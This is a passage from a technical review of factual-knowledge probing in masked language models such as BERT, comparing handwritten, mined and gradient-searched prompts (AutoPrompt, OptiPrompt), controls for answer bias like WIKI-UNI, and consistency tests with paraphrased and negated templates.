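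The results for BERT-large support Jiang and colleagues more strongly. The best single-template method still beats the handwritten templates when distinct answers count equally, by 28.1% to 25.7%. The ensembles improve on the handwritten templates for both models, though the gain is less than half as large on this stricter measure (3.8 points instead of 8.5 for BERT-base). Jiang and colleagues suggest this is partly because fitting the ensemble weights on every labelled fact favours ordinary accuracy.

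Some facts are easy to guess from a name, such as the birthplace of someone with an Italian name. Zhong and colleagues report that removing the facts with the most helpful names lowers BERT-base's accuracy with handwritten templates to 21.8%, below the 23.8% majority baseline for the remaining facts. With Jiang and colleagues' best single templates, it reaches 28.7%. Guessing from names therefore can't fully explain the improvement, although this is again ordinary accuracy, which gives full credit when the correct answer is a common one.

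Luck can affect the any-template score the most, because that score counts the lucky answers from every template. A relation in this test has about 150 distinct answers on average. Suppose each of forty templates always gave the same answer, whatever the subject, and no two templates gave the same one. Together they would get every fact with one of those forty answers right, covering about 27% of the distinct answers, without any knowledge of the subjects. BERT does not behave this badly, but nobody knows how much of the 52.6% came from lucky answers of this kind.

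Jiang and colleagues tried rewriting templates by masking one word at a time and letting BERT replace it with a word that suited the labelled facts, but they left this step out of their final method. Accuracy fell from 31.9% to 30.2% with the best single template and from 38.1% to 37.5% with the weighted ensemble, while the any-template score rose from 47.9% to 50.8%. They read the rise as a sign that the method could discover better templates, but it could equally come from templates that are wrong in more varied ways.

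The score can also understate what BERT knows. Jiang and colleagues accept one answer per fact, so BERT gets no credit for naming another language that a person speaks. It could also know a fact that none of the templates retrieves. So 52.6% isn't an upper bound on BERT's knowledge either, only on the accuracy someone could achieve by choosing one of these templates for each fact.

### Templates that ask a different question

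The argument also assumes that every template expresses the same fact, which mined templates often don't. The best one for religion, "x who converted to ___", beat the handwritten template by 60 points, but it is false of most people with a religion, who never converted to it. Mining also produced "x died at his home in ___" for place of death and "x is elected ___" for a position held. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, criticise the collection on these grounds, giving the example "x to meet ___" for the place where someone worked.

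A template with the wrong meaning may still retrieve real knowledge. If BERT associates a person with Islam, "converted to" may produce the word "Islam" because the name of a religion almost has to follow. The result is then evidence of an association between two words, but we can learn little from it about whether BERT represents the person as a Muslim, a convert or a scholar of Islam. Other wordings may work by narrowing the range of answers. For example, the ensemble for religion gave a weight of 0.19 to "___ tirthankara x". "Tirthankara" is a title for the great teachers of Jainism, so the template would strongly hint at the answer for a few subjects but make no sense for the rest.

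Zhao and colleagues built a cleaner collection of templates for the same 41 relations. They wrote five for each relation by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase each template 19 times, and had people remove the poor ones, ending with 4,100 templates.

### The role of labelled facts

These improved scores are not strictly zero-shot. Jiang and colleagues used nearly 39,000 labelled facts to rank templates and fit weights, and they needed known subject-object pairs to mine the templates. Perez and colleagues criticise researchers for tuning prompts on many more examples than they disclose. That criticism applies here, although Jiang and colleagues are open about what they did.

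Using labelled examples to tune a prompt matters more for the lower bound when the prompt can carry more information from the labels. Choosing one template out of forty conveys at most about five bits per relation, which is far too little to teach BERT hundreds of facts but enough to pick a wording that favours the most common answer. Forty fitted weights can carry more. Later researchers used a gradient-based search to write the whole template, which can carry far more information about the answers.

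Adolphs and colleagues used labels more directly and got about the same improvement. They put ten solved examples of the relation before the question, choosing examples whose subjects BERT represents as similar to the question's subject. BERT-base scored 40.0%, against 39.6% for the weighted ensemble. On BERT-large, the relations that improved most were mainly ambiguous ones such as "x is a ___". Accuracy on "x is the capital of ___", which is already clear, fell by 8 to 16 points with one to five examples. This fits the idea that many of BERT's failures with handwritten templates occurred because the templates didn't specify what kind of answer was expected.

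The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because a similar subject often has the same answer. BERT-large first suggested that Rodmarton, an English village, was a "farmer". After the example "Nantmor is a village." it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%, but the example contains the answer. With ten randomly chosen examples, BERT-base scored 36.5%. On a separate set of questions about birth and death, solved examples lowered accuracy. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been guessing places of birth and death from people's names and that the examples interfered with this guessing.

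### What happens to comparisons between models

The choice of template can change the measured gap between two models. Jiang and colleagues compared BERT-base with ERNIE, a similar model that also receives information about people, places and things from a knowledge base. ERNIE led by 1.0 point with the handwritten templates and by 4.2 points with the weighted ensembles, so the handwritten templates did not understate both models' knowledge equally. The researchers conclude that effective querying makes the differences between good models clearer.

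Another of their experiments complicates this. The 4.2-point lead comes from ensembles whose weights they fitted separately to each model, but they also tested each model with the weights fitted to the other.

| Templates | BERT-base | ERNIE | ERNIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 32.1 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble, weights fitted to each model | 39.6 | 43.8 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble, weights fitted to BERT | 39.6 | 40.5 | 0.9 |
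| Ensemble, weights fitted to ERNIE | 39.5 | 43.8 | 4.3 |

BERT does equally well with either set of weights, while ERNIE loses 3.3 points with those fitted to BERT. When both models use BERT's weights, ERNIE's lead falls back to about one point. With mined templates alone and BERT's weights, ERNIE is 0.2 points behind. These scores are consistent with two explanations for the larger lead. ERNIE may store more facts and need its own wording to retrieve them, as Jiang and colleagues assume, or it may have gained more from the labelled facts.

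The choice of template also affects the measured benefit of model size. BERT-large leads BERT-base by only 1.2 points with handwritten templates, but by 5.3 points with the best single-template method for each model. Anyone reading only LAMA's original table, which uses the handwritten templates, would conclude that tripling the number of parameters hardly helps.

### Later tests of recall

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to remove several of LAMA's weaknesses. Within each relation every answer is equally common, and they filtered out subjects whose names give the answer away. They also had the model choose from a set of possible answers instead of filling in a blank. For each answer, they write out the full sentence ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala."), mask its tokens in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the original tokens. The sentence with the highest total is the model's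 choice. This method allows answers of more than one token, whereas requiring single-token answers would exclude about 63% of LAMA's facts for RoBERTa-base.

BERT-base scores 18.4% on BEAR, against 4.7% for random guessing. This is lower than the 31.1% on LAMA, but it is better evidence for premise 2 because favouring one answer no longer raises the score. BERT therefore does recall some facts, but it is still sensitive to wording. On capitals, its accuracy fell by about 80% when the template said that a country "has its governmental seat in" a city. Llama 2, a much larger left-to-right model, showed no such drop. BERT's overall average hardly varied between the three templates per relation (the standard error was 0.4 points), presumably because gains on some relations offset losses on others, as they did with Jiang and colleagues' single templates. A stable average is therefore weak evidence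 that wording doesn't matter.

In an update with five templates per relation, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found that newer masked models recall little more than older ones. ModernBERT-large, from 2024, averaged 22.0%, against 19.3% for BERT-large and 21.1% for RoBERTa-large. They also compared each model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy. With one template, BERT-base was far too confident, and the two differed by about 45 percentage points on average. The gap shrank to about 22 points when they averaged confidence over the five templates, counting zero wherever a template gave a different answer. Part of that improvement is automatic, because adding zeros lowers confidence that was too high. Even so, a high probability under one template is poor evidence that BERT knows a fact.

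The choice of template still matters for larger models. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) reports how accurately a 13-billion-parameter model recalls birthplaces with twenty templates. Accuracy ranged from 2.3% with "x's starting point was" to 21.5% with "x was born and raised in". The plain "x was born in" scored 19.6%. The best template again asks for more than the fact being tested, since many people grow up somewhere other than their birthplace. The paper reports an average of about 10.6% over all twenty templates. This average would be a poor lower bound, because it is about half of what the model achieves with an ordinary sentence. It measures how often the model recalls a birthplace when someone asks in an arbitrary way.

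The strongest recent evidence that models know more than their outputs show comes from left-to-right models and does not depend on templates. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones, averaged over all ways of asking, though it used one wording per question to save computation. It ranked the answers both by the model's own output probabilities and with a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state. The classifier ranked them better in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, it put the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four relations, so some of its advantage could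 come from patterns in those labels, as with Jiang and colleagues' fitted weights.

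## Prompts found by search: when a high score overstates what the model knows

Jiang and colleagues chose among templates that people had written or that came from real text. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (*AutoPrompt*, 2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense to a reader. Their algorithm picks each token by its effect on labelled examples. For film reviews, it added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___." to the end of the text. With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of SST-2 correctly, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt.

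The search for a prompt uses labels, so the resulting scores are not zero-shot. The search can raise a score by finding a wording that brings out what the model learned in training, or by building information about the answers into the prompt.

### How AutoPrompt searches

AutoPrompt puts a few extra tokens next to the blank, the same ones for every input. The search fills them in like this:

1. Set every extra token to [MASK].
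2. Run the model on a batch of labelled examples and compute the gradient g of the right answer's log-probability with respect to the vector that represents one of the extra tokens. The gradient is the direction in which changing that vector would raise the probability fastest.
3. Take the dot product of g with the vector e(w) of every token w in the vocabulary. Swapping the current token for w changes the log-probability by roughly (e(w) − e(current)) · g. Since e(current) · g is the same for every candidate, e(w) · g is enough to rank them. Keep the best 10 to 100.
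4. Insert each of these candidates in turn, run the model on another batch, and keep the one that makes the right answers most probable.
5. Repeat, and finally return the prompt that did best on labelled examples held back from the search.

For sentiment, AutoPrompt also chooses the label words. It trains a simple classifier to predict the class from the network's vector at the blank, then picks the vocabulary entries that the classifier scores highest for each class. For RoBERTa, these included "marvelous" and "philanthrop" for positive reviews and "worse" and "incompetence" for negative ones.

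For fact recall, Shin and colleagues ran a separate search for each of LAMA's 41 relations, using up to about 1,000 training facts that are not in the test. They excluded proper nouns and all answers to the training facts from the templates to prevent "cheating", in which the search writes common answers into the template.

| Test | Model | Handwritten | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 63.2 | 82.3 |
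| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 85.2 | 91.4 |
| LAMA | BERT-base | 31.1 | 43.3 |
| LAMA, shared vocabulary | BERT-base | 30.6 | 44.6 |
| LAMA, shared vocabulary | RoBERTa-large | 23.6 | 38.6 |

The last two rows come from *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021), which compares models using only facts whose answers are single tokens in every model's vocabulary.

BERT trails RoBERTa by 22 points with the handwritten sentiment prompt ("this movie was ___.", with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the label words) but by only 9 with searched prompts, so the handwritten prompt made the gap look much larger. The search changed the label words as well as the template, and using three label words per class instead of one added about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa.

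On LAMA, one searched template per relation beats Jiang and colleagues' weighted ensemble, which scored 39.6%. Shin and colleagues conclude that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". But when neither handwritten nor searched prompts did much better than chance in early trials on RTE and a paraphrase task, they decline to infer that BERT lacks these abilities. Counting high scores as knowledge while ignoring low ones is reasonable for a lower bound, but only if the high scores can't come from the labels used in the search.

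### Templates that always give the same answer

Zhong and colleagues examined BERT's predictions with AutoPrompt's templates. For six relations, BERT predicted the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The template for the position a person held, "x explorers voting municipal ↔ consecrated ___.", produced "bishop" for every person in the test. Predicting "bishop" every time scores 27.2%, against 8.0% for the handwritten template, and requires no information about any of the people. Excluding answers from the templates didn't prevent this, because "consecrated" is enough to suggest a bishop.

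Readable templates can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues' method changed "x has the position of ___" to "x has the position of a ___", which raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, though the true share is 27.3%.

Choosing any five tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 can carry about 74 bits of information from the labels into the prompt, compared with about five bits for choosing one of forty templates. Free choice of tokens therefore gives much more room to steer BERT towards a particular answer.

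### OptiPrompt and its controls

Zhong and colleagues then removed the restriction to real tokens. BERT-base represents each input token as a vector of 768 numbers. Their method, OptiPrompt, places several vectors that need not match any token around the blank and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(o | t(s))

where D is the set of training facts for a relation, s and o are a fact's subject and object, and t(s) is the subject followed by the tuned vectors and the blank. BERT's own weights stay fixed. The best version starts from the vectors of the handwritten template's words and scores 48.6% on LAMA, against 42.2% for AutoPrompt's published templates in the same evaluation. Five vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, so OptiPrompt has much more room than AutoPrompt to absorb information from the labels.

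Zhong and colleagues tested how well LAMA's facts could be predicted from the training data alone, without a language model. Although the training and test facts don't overlap, always giving the most common training answer scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which links individual words in the subject's name to answers, scored 24.6%. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names belong to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

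With OptiPrompt, a network with BERT's architecture but random weights scored 19.9% on the facts with a shared vocabulary, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT-base. The random network got nearly all of its correct answers by giving the most common answer.

The 31-point difference between 50.8 and 19.9 could understate BERT's knowledge, because BERT may recall many of the facts that the random network got right by giving a popular answer. It could also overstate that knowledge, since a trained network gives the search more to exploit. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the random network but still found the template that makes the real BERT always answer "bishop", so a score of zero on this control doesn't show that a method learns nothing from the labels.

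Splitting the test facts into easy and hard ones shows more clearly how much of a score reflects what the model knows. Zhong and colleagues called a fact easy if Naive Bayes or either of two fine-tuned BERT models predicted it correctly, and hard otherwise. One BERT had all its weights randomised before fine-tuning, and the other had only its token vectors randomised.

| Template | Hard facts (23,493) | Easy facts (10,546) | All facts (34,039) |
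|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single templates | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement could have come from the labels. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that it is better both at learning from the training facts and at eliciting facts already stored in BERT. They caution that some hard facts may still be predictable from the training data in ways their classifiers missed.

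The scores for individual relations suggest that part of the gain on hard facts comes from replacing poor handwritten templates. Religion, citizenship and continent, which all had poor templates, account for about two fifths of OptiPrompt's gain and about four fifths of AutoPrompt's. The templates for religion and citizenship had the adjective-for-noun mismatch described earlier. The template for continents was "x is located in ___", which BERT completed with "Wales" for the mountain Snowdon. Neither method improved accuracy on hard facts about birthplaces, where the handwritten template, "x was born in ___", is already clear.

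Searching for prompts can also raise the overall score while making the model worse at recalling facts. For questions about which instrument a musician plays, AutoPrompt raised overall accuracy from 7.6% to 23.1% but lowered accuracy on the hard facts from 7.5% to 0.8%. The search had found a template that nearly always produces "piano".

The random network also helps compare models. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large leads BERT-base by 1.9 points. When both have random weights, BERT-large does slightly worse, so its lead is unlikely to come from learning more from the labels.

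### What BERT answers when the subject is missing

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested the same suspicion without training anything. They masked the subject as well as the object, so that BERT-large had to complete "[MASK] was born in [MASK]." They compared the resulting probabilities for each answer with how often BERT gave that answer when the subjects were included. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations, whether the templates were handwritten, mined or generated by AutoPrompt.

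They also built WIKI-UNI, a set of about 70,000 facts covering LAMA's relations in which every answer within a relation is equally common. BERT's five most frequent answers per relation still made up 52% of its responses on WIKI-UNI, compared with 58% on LAMA, even though the five most common correct answers cover only 8% of WIKI-UNI. Accuracy with handwritten templates fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

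Cao and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that earlier good results mainly measured how well the answers a template makes most likely matched the most common answers in the test. Giving one constant answer per relation would score under 2% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT must be using the subjects a good deal to reach 16.5%. Some of the drop in score may also be because WIKI-UNI samples Wikidata at random and so includes more obscure facts.

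Their case against the higher-scoring templates found by search is stronger. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the answers BERT gives when the prompt has no subject with the correct answers in LAMA. The divergence fell from 12.3 for handwritten templates to 10.4 for mined ones and 10.3 for AutoPrompt, while accuracy rose from 30.4% to 39.5% and 40.4%. For example, the best mined template for where a person worked was "x was born in ___". It scored 40.3%, against 11.0% for "x used to work in ___", because the answers BERT favours with it fit the test much better.

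Three averages changing together don't show how much of the gain comes from this fit. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) provide a better estimate for BERT-base in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*. They scored each kind of template on LAMA and WIKI-UNI, along with a strategy that ignores the subject and always gives the answer the template is most biased towards.

| Template | LAMA | LAMA, favourite answer only | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
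|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 | 5.2 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 38.1 | 6.4 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 13.5 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4 | 16.5 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates falls from 12.3 points on LAMA to 3.1 on WIKI-UNI, and AutoPrompt's lead falls from 6.8 points to 0.6. By this estimate, about three quarters of OptiPrompt's gain and nine tenths of AutoPrompt's depend on some answers being more common than others.

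WIKI-UNI could be unfair to searched templates, since a template that favours "bishop" is at a disadvantage when that answer is rare. To test this, Xu and colleagues took the network's final vector at the blank, subtracted the vector it produces when the subject is masked, and predicted the answer from the difference. The last column shows the results. If a bias towards common answers had been hiding better recall, OptiPrompt's lead should have grown after this correction, but it shrank to 1.5 points.

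The estimate is lower than the 8.7-point gain on hard facts partly because Xu and colleagues let BERT choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. A template then gets no credit for indicating the answer type, which seems to be much of what a good template contributes. Cao and colleagues found the same when they put ten solved examples before each question. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%, but among answers of the right type, the correct one ranked higher in 33% of cases and lower in 31%.

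*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) reports a related pattern in the correlation between the correct answer's rank when the subject is present and its rank when the subject is masked. The correlation is 0.26 for handwritten templates, 0.38 for AutoPrompt and 0.43 for P-tuning, another method that tunes vectors.

### Choosing a prompt with only a few labels

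A high score can also mislead because few users could reproduce it. Someone with five labelled examples can't run these searches properly, and may not even be able to pick the best of a dozen existing prompts. Perez and colleagues tested this kind of prompt selection on nine GPT-type models, using LAMA facts with the easily guessed names removed. For each relation they had about twelve templates, mostly from Jiang and colleagues, and five solved examples. The examples served both as demonstrations in the input and as the only evidence for choosing a template.

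One study tested two standard ways to choose a template. Cross-validation hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the rest. Minimum description length checks how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. Templates chosen by these methods scored 5 to 7 points below the best template, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average template and the best one. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average template only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases its choice lowered accuracy by about 13 points. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. Some of the 5 to 7 points may be due to chance, since the study estimated each template's accuracy on only 120 facts, and the highest of twelve such estimates will tend to be too high.

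Perez and colleagues' experiment with a masked model varied training settings instead of prompts. It used ADAPET, a few-shot method built on ALBERT, a variant of BERT. Over eight tasks, ADAPET averaged 77.2% with the best settings and 73.9% with average ones. Settings chosen from 32 examples did no better than average, at 73.0% and 73.4% for the two selection methods. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated what language models can do with a few examples. Their conclusion is about how well a method works in practice, so the best template's score could still be a fair measure of what the model can recall.

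### Eliciting and teaching

The natural reply to these criticisms is that a searched prompt still shows the model can produce the output. Shin and colleagues argue similarly that prompting gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because it adds few or no parameters. The weights never change and every input gets the same extra tokens, so when BERT gives different answers for two subjects, the difference must come from how the model processes their names.

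This is correct, but it doesn't cover answers that stay the same. It also proves too little, because a network with random weights can produce correct outputs too. To demonstrate an ability, the model must do better than the same search could with a network that never had it.

For sentiment, there is much stronger evidence that BERT already had most of the ability before the prompt search. SST-2 is almost evenly balanced, so always giving the same answer would score only about 51%. BERT scored 82.3% with AutoPrompt, but an older type of network trained on the same task scored 82.8%, so the score alone doesn't show that BERT already had the ability. The small size of the prompt is better evidence. AutoPrompt used at most six extra tokens and five label words per class, which can hold about 250 bits, probably too little to teach a network which of thousands of words and phrases are favourable.

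*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in any one context, and as known only if the model recalls it however the question is phrased. So a searched template could at best show that BERT has encoded a fact. Even that requires ruling out lucky answers, which the "any one context" standard doesn't do by itself. Scores can also be too low. Zhao and colleagues found that models hold more facts than even the best template retrieves.

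Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define training as eliciting an ability if it brings out structure the model already contained, and as teaching one if it adds structure the model lacked. Both can start from the same zero-shot accuracy and improve with more data, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Keeping the weights frozen doesn't show which one happened either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the difference depends not on the training method but on whether training makes accessible behaviour more likely or extends what the model can reach.

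For fact recall, the best evidence that a prompt elicits what the model already knows is higher accuracy on questions where the labels used in the search don't help. These are facts that classifiers fitted to the same labels get wrong, preferably from a test in which all answers are equally common. Running the search on a random network gives a rough idea of how much the labels can supply alone, and masking the subject shows which answers a template makes likely regardless of the subject.

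Donoway and colleagues add a measure of how much a model absorbs from its labels. Before training on each example, they record how many bits the model would need to encode the correct label, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives that label. They add these up over n examples and subtract n times the finished model's average cost on new examples:

EDL = Σ loss before training on example i − n × final test loss

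Suppose two models start at a loss of 1 bit per label and end at 0.2 after 100 examples (invented figures). The first reaches 0.2 after five examples, so it has absorbed about 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 and absorbs about 40 bits. The first looks more like a model that needed the examples only to identify the task.

Some evidence from left-to-right models suggests that existing knowledge speeds up learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical terms and their identifiers in a standard catalogue. The strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a pair was whether the original model already contained it but didn't reliably produce it.

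Speed alone would be a poor test of OptiPrompt, though. A handful of examples is enough to learn that "midfielder" is the usual answer for athletes' positions, and learning this would look much like eliciting knowledge. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar problem with output format, which a model also learns quickly, obscuring how fast it can acquire the ability itself. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens, but this wouldn't help when the prompt has learned a common answer. A test like WIKI-UNI would help, because giving the same answer every time scores almost nothing on it.

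## Paraphrases, negations and misleading instructions

Another way to tell recall from luck is to ask for the same fact in several wordings. BERT may answer "bishop" correctly because one template favours bishops, but it is less likely to be right by luck across nine templates, since different templates tend to favour different answers. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a test of how often BERT and similar models give the same answer to paraphrases. Prompts can also be reworded to change their meaning, in which case a model that takes the wording into account should change its answer.

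### Does knowing a fact require answering every paraphrase?

On the stricter view, a model that knows a fact gives the same answer to every paraphrase of the question. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare how language model researchers use the word "know" with how philosophers define it. Their example is a model that completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with "Berlin" but answers "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany". One definition they adapt, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, equates knowledge with true belief but requires beliefs to cohere. Under this definition, a model believes a statement only if it is more confident in that statement than in the alternatives, believes whatever follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. The model in the example fails because the paraphrase follows from the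 original. Fierro and colleagues point out that LAMA is much more lenient, since one successful wording is enough to credit a model with knowing a fact.

The opposing view is that a model can fail to retrieve knowledge it has. Petroni and colleagues express this view with their database analogy, and Gekhman and colleagues found cases that fit it, where a model's internal state favoured a correct answer that the model never produced.

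Part of this disagreement is about the word "know". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* avoids that part by distinguishing encoded facts from known facts. The factual question is whether a model that gets an item right with some wordings and wrong with others drew its right answers from stored information. If it did, the correct answer should still rank higher under the failing wordings than it does when the subject is masked. Help that contains no information about the answer should also recover these items much more often than items the model never got right.

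*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports a result of the second kind for 13 left-to-right models. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the study had it continue a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer directly. When models designed for step-by-step reasoning could reason first, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Some of the encoded facts may have been easier to work out, but the difference is large enough to support the retrieval view for these models.

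These models had more trouble with rare facts and reversed questions than with paraphrases. A reversed question might ask which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. In 104 comparisons between two phrasings, the overall distribution of scores never differed significantly, though scores on individual facts may still have changed. BERT can't write out its reasoning, so for masked models the evidence has to come mainly from comparing templates.

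### How ParaRel measures consistency

Elazar and colleagues began with LAMA's handwritten template for each relation. They added the correct paraphrases from Jiang and colleagues' templates, searched Wikipedia for more wordings, and wrote others themselves. Two more experts corrected the collection and discarded templates they could not agree on. This left 328 templates for 38 relations, an average of 8.63 per relation. Graduate students judged 156 of the paraphrases and agreed with the researchers on 95.5%.

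The standard for a paraphrase is fairly loose. "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y" count as equivalent, although people sometimes call themselves natives of a place where they grew up but weren't born. A few of the answers that change between paraphrases may therefore be reasonable.

The consistency measure uses 31 relations in which each subject has only one correct answer. For each fact, the model chooses from the relation's possible answers, such as cities for a birthplace. With n templates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

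consistency = pairs of templates with the same answer ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a model fills in four templates about the capital of France with Paris, Paris, Lyon and Paris. Its accuracy is 75%. Its consistency, the share of template pairs with matching answers, is only 50%, because three of the six pairs match. If all four answers were Lyon, accuracy would be 0% and consistency 100%.

The table gives averages over the 31 relations. Accuracy is measured with LAMA's original template alone, and is higher than the LAMA scores given earlier mainly because the model chooses from a restricted list. The last two columns show the share of facts that a model gets right with at least one template and with every template, respectively.

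| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with any template | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.2 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7 | 60.9 | 64.9 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 56.2 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 22.5 |
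| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 16.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 23.8 |

(Whole-word masking is a variant of BERT's training that hides all the pieces of a word together.)

A model with a consistency of 61.1% can still give the same answer for most templates. It would get exactly that score if, for every fact, seven of nine templates gave one answer and the other two gave another. Consistency also varies widely between relations, with BERT-large at 92% on capitals and 44% on which company owns something. Even when two templates shared their vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers in 21% of cases. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that two multilingual models were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less so in other languages.

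The last two columns show how much the number of facts a model knows depends on the definition of knowledge. BERT-large gets 29.5% of facts right with every template, 34.3% with none, and the remaining 36% with only some. Counting a fact as known if at least one template gets it right gives more than twice as many known facts as requiring every template to.

The strict definition doesn't rule out luck either. Always giving the most common answer gets 23.1% of facts right with every template. BERT-large beats this baseline by only about six points, and both versions of RoBERTa fall below it.

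Elazar and colleagues also split the facts by whether any template retrieved the right answer. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right at least once and 48.1% on the rest. They conclude that models are more consistent when they can retrieve the knowledge. This split may understate the gap, because a model that varies its answers has more chances to give the right one, which puts some inconsistent cases in the first group. But if several templates lead the model to the same common answer, it will be both correct and consistent on facts with that answer without recalling them, so the gap is only modest support for their conclusion.

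The 48.1% is surprisingly high for facts that BERT-large never got right. In one example, the model named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger with all three templates, even though the product's name contains the right answer. A stable association with the wrong company can make templates agree as easily as knowledge of the right one can.

### Training a model to be consistent

If inconsistency is partly a retrieval problem, training a model to treat paraphrases alike should make more facts accessible without teaching it those facts. Elazar and colleagues tested this by continuing BERT-base's training with the loss

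L = λL_c + L_MLM

Here L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting masked words, applied to filled-in templates, and λ sets the weight of L_c. L_c measures how much the answer probabilities differ between templates by summing the KL divergence in both directions for every pair. Training used three relations, such as the original language of a film, and the results below cover 25 others.

| Further training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every template |
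|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Masked-word loss only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Majority baseline | 24.4 | 100.0 | 24.4 |

Using both losses raised the share of facts BERT got right with every template by 5.9 points. Training on three unrelated relations is unlikely to have taught BERT those facts, so this is some of the better evidence that it stored facts it could not reliably retrieve. The masked-word loss alone produced 3.6 of the 5.9 points, so practice at filling in templates seems to have helped more than the consistency loss. The improvement didn't carry over to a standard reading-comprehension test or to paraphrased questions from it.

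With the consistency loss alone, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell below the majority baseline. A model can satisfy this loss by giving the same probabilities for every question, and the masked-word loss discourages this.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, attribute models' sensitivity to wording to the choice of masked words in ordinary training. A sentence such as "[MASK] is an American war film directed by Steven Spielberg" has several correct answers, but training rewards only one. They continued training on blanks with a single correct answer according to Wikidata, and report that recall became more robust to changes in wording.

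### Negated templates

A model's answers should be consistent only across prompts that mean the same thing. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) changed the meaning of LAMA's templates by adding words such as "not". They reasoned that "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]" and its negation should have no correct answers in common.

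BERT often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. On LAMA's 23 relations with one correct answer per subject, adding a negation left BERT-large's top answer unchanged for 45.0% of facts, and BERT-base's for 52.1%. BERT-large completed both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly", and gave it a higher probability in the negated version. Negation also had little effect on how BERT-large ranked the other candidate words. Changing the subject, for example from Einstein to Newton, generally altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

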